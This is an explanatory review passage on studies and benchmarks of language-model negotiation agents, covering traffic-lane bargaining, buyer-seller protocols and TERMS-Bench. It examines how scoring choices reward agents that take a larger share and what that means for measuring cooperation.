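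Aggressive agents agreed less often when both sides had the same amount of traffic (one of 15 trials, compared with 35% of the others), although equal traffic made the fair solution more obvious. An even split can't serve as a focal point if both agents insist on more than half. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), a companion analysis of all 1,080 trials, found that every failed negotiation included at least one agent that raised its claim after its opponent had pressured or dismissed it. This happened in only 2.7% of successful negotiations.

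Fair agents sometimes had conflicting ideas of fairness. In one published transcript, self-driving cars outnumbered human drivers two to one. The self-driving cars' agent claimed 70% of the road, mainly because it represented more traffic. The human drivers' agent claimed 40% because people react more slowly and need more space to drive safely. Giving every vehicle the same space and giving every vehicle the same safety margin are both defensible, but here they lead to different divisions. The agents settled in the third round on 65% and 35%, close to the ratio of the traffic.

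This is the nearest thing to normative disagreement in the negotiation studies discussed here, but it isn't a clear example. Both agents came from the same model and had the same instructions, and each argued for the principle that favoured its own side. The self-driving cars' agent also wrote privately that it should start aggressively to leave room for compromise. Still, bluffing doesn't explain all of the conflict, because the agents' private targets in the first round, 65% and 40%, also add up to more than the whole road.

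Such conflicts rarely delayed a deal. Fair pairs averaged 1.10 rounds, so more than 90% of them must have made compatible claims in the first round. Agents can make compatible claims even if they disagree about what is fair. If one agent claims 60% because it thinks the other side deserves 40%, and the other claims only 33%, they have a deal but leave 7% of the road unused. Some of the unclaimed road could therefore come from agents that had different ideas of fairness and were each generous to the other side.

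A fair agent can also become less accommodating when it has a principled argument to use. In half of the experiments, the agents received background information on traffic, including that human drivers need more space. When a fair agent representing the human drivers faced an aggressive opponent, removing this information raised the agreement rate from 54.81% to 70.37%. Zhou and colleagues note that the fair agent had been using the drivers' need for space as a safety argument to justify larger claims.

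### How the rules change the ranking

In the traffic game, two agents can both want a deal and still fail because their claims overlap. Other protocols make this kind of failure impossible. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, which the other side could accept. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. As with the desk, one term (the quantity) determined the surplus, and the other (the payment) divided it.

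In the main self-play experiment with nine models, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Unfamiliar partners again did well, with the best models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reaching agreement in all 1,440 of their negotiations with one another. The ability to talk may not explain these results, because copies of a model still agreed 96.4% of the time when they exchanged only numbers. Once one side makes an offer, the two no longer have to guess the same answer independently, as they do in Bach or Stravinsky.

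Conflict over the terms showed up as delay instead. The agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Whether this matters depends on how much the experimenters discount the gains for each round. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 98.7% efficiency when Liang and Xu counted only the final contract. After they discounted the gains for delay, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first of the nine models with 79.3% and Qwen3-Max came last with 50.8%.

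The agreement rate also included deals that one side should have refused. The weakest model from each company agreed in 96.8% of negotiations, but in 19.2% one side accepted an expected loss. That share was 36.2% for GPT-4o Mini and zero for the flagship models in self-play.

Self-play is especially uninformative about the division of gains. Whatever a model gains as the buyer, its copy gives up as the seller, so every model averages exactly half across the two roles. The flagship models got these shares:

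| Model | Buyer, against itself | Buyer, against others | Seller, against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Cross-play suggests that Qwen3-Max is mostly a weak seller, though self-play alone might make it look like an extraordinarily tough buyer. But the choice of model mattered less than the discount factors that the prompt assigned to the two sides. In the negotiations between companies, the buyer averaged 81% when delay reduced the buyer's payoff a little and the seller's a lot, and 46% when the reverse was true.

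Private information can change how much better one model negotiates than another. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which an agent negotiates a price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart follows a fixed program with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining style. Zhang and colleagues compared each agent with a near-optimal strategy, and then told the agent the hidden facts. This closed the whole gap with the near-optimal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7 but almost none of it for GPT-4o Mini, which couldn't use the information.

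Some changes to a negotiation leave the ranking of models largely unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with those of real Amazon products, the rankings of 11 models in the two versions had a correlation of 0.90.

The payoff structure matters more in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where some goals reward parties gradually as they make commitments, while others give no reward until every required commitment is in place. The benchmark combines randomly generated games with games based on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise. Pairs of parties agree on commitments that are binding, like CoopEval's contracts. The players are planning programs and learning algorithms, not language models.

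If a goal requires commitments from three countries, a deal between two of them may bring immediate costs and no benefit until the third joins. A program whose choices are based only on immediate payoffs will reject that deal, although it can do well when goals pay off gradually. Benac and colleagues found that no method was best in every type of game, and they warn against comparing scores from different protocols. Their main score is the total gain compared with no negotiation, so it doesn't show whether every party benefited or how the parties divided the gains.

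### When a high score means taking more

A negotiation benchmark can measure almost nothing but the conflict over division, which a social dilemma can leave out. TERMS-Bench calls its headline measure "surplus efficiency", but it is the evaluated agent's own share of the surplus. Price is the only term negotiated, so once there is a deal, the agent can raise its score only by leaving less for the counterpart.

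The table shows four of the 13 models. The counterpart's share is what remains after subtracting the agent's share from the agreement rate:

| Model | Own share (rank) | Counterpart's share | Agreement rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% (1) | 30% | 99.3% (5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% (2) | 27% | 95.1% (12) |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% (11) | 46% | 99.4% (4) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52% (12) | 48% | 99.9% (1) |

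ByteDance's Doubao almost always reached a deal and divided the gains nearly equally, yet it ranked second to last. GLM-5.1 missed about 5% of possible deals but ranked second because it took so much of the surplus in the deals it made. There is good reason for a cooperation benchmark to rank Doubao above GLM-5.1.

What the smaller findings mean also depends on what the test is for. Every model got a smaller share when the counterpart's messages revealed its bargaining style, partly because agents conceded too much to a friendly counterpart. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but someone who wanted agents to return goodwill might welcome it, up to a point. Another part of the benchmark tests whether agents take advantage of a counterpart under time pressure, and a higher share there is even harder to describe as cooperation.

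None of this makes TERMS-Bench a bad test of how well an agent represents one side of a negotiation. A person who sends an agent to buy a car wants a low price, and an agent that concedes too easily serves that person badly. The benchmark also includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, and the models almost never agreed to a deal in those. But a developer could not use the score to show that an agent is cooperative.

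Even within one benchmark, the choice of score can change which deal ranks higher. Besides its main score, AgenticPay gives each side a score based on that side's gains alone. If the seller of the desk immediately got $125 with express delivery instead of the even deal at $100, the seller's own score would rise from 60 to 93, while the main score would fall from 100 to 44.

Selecting agents for the size of the share they win could also make agreement less likely when two of them negotiate with each other. In the traffic study, an aggressive agent for the human drivers reached a deal in 84% of trials against a fair opponent, but in only 32% against an aggressive one. TERMS-Bench can't show this effect because its counterpart follows the same program however hard the agent bargains.
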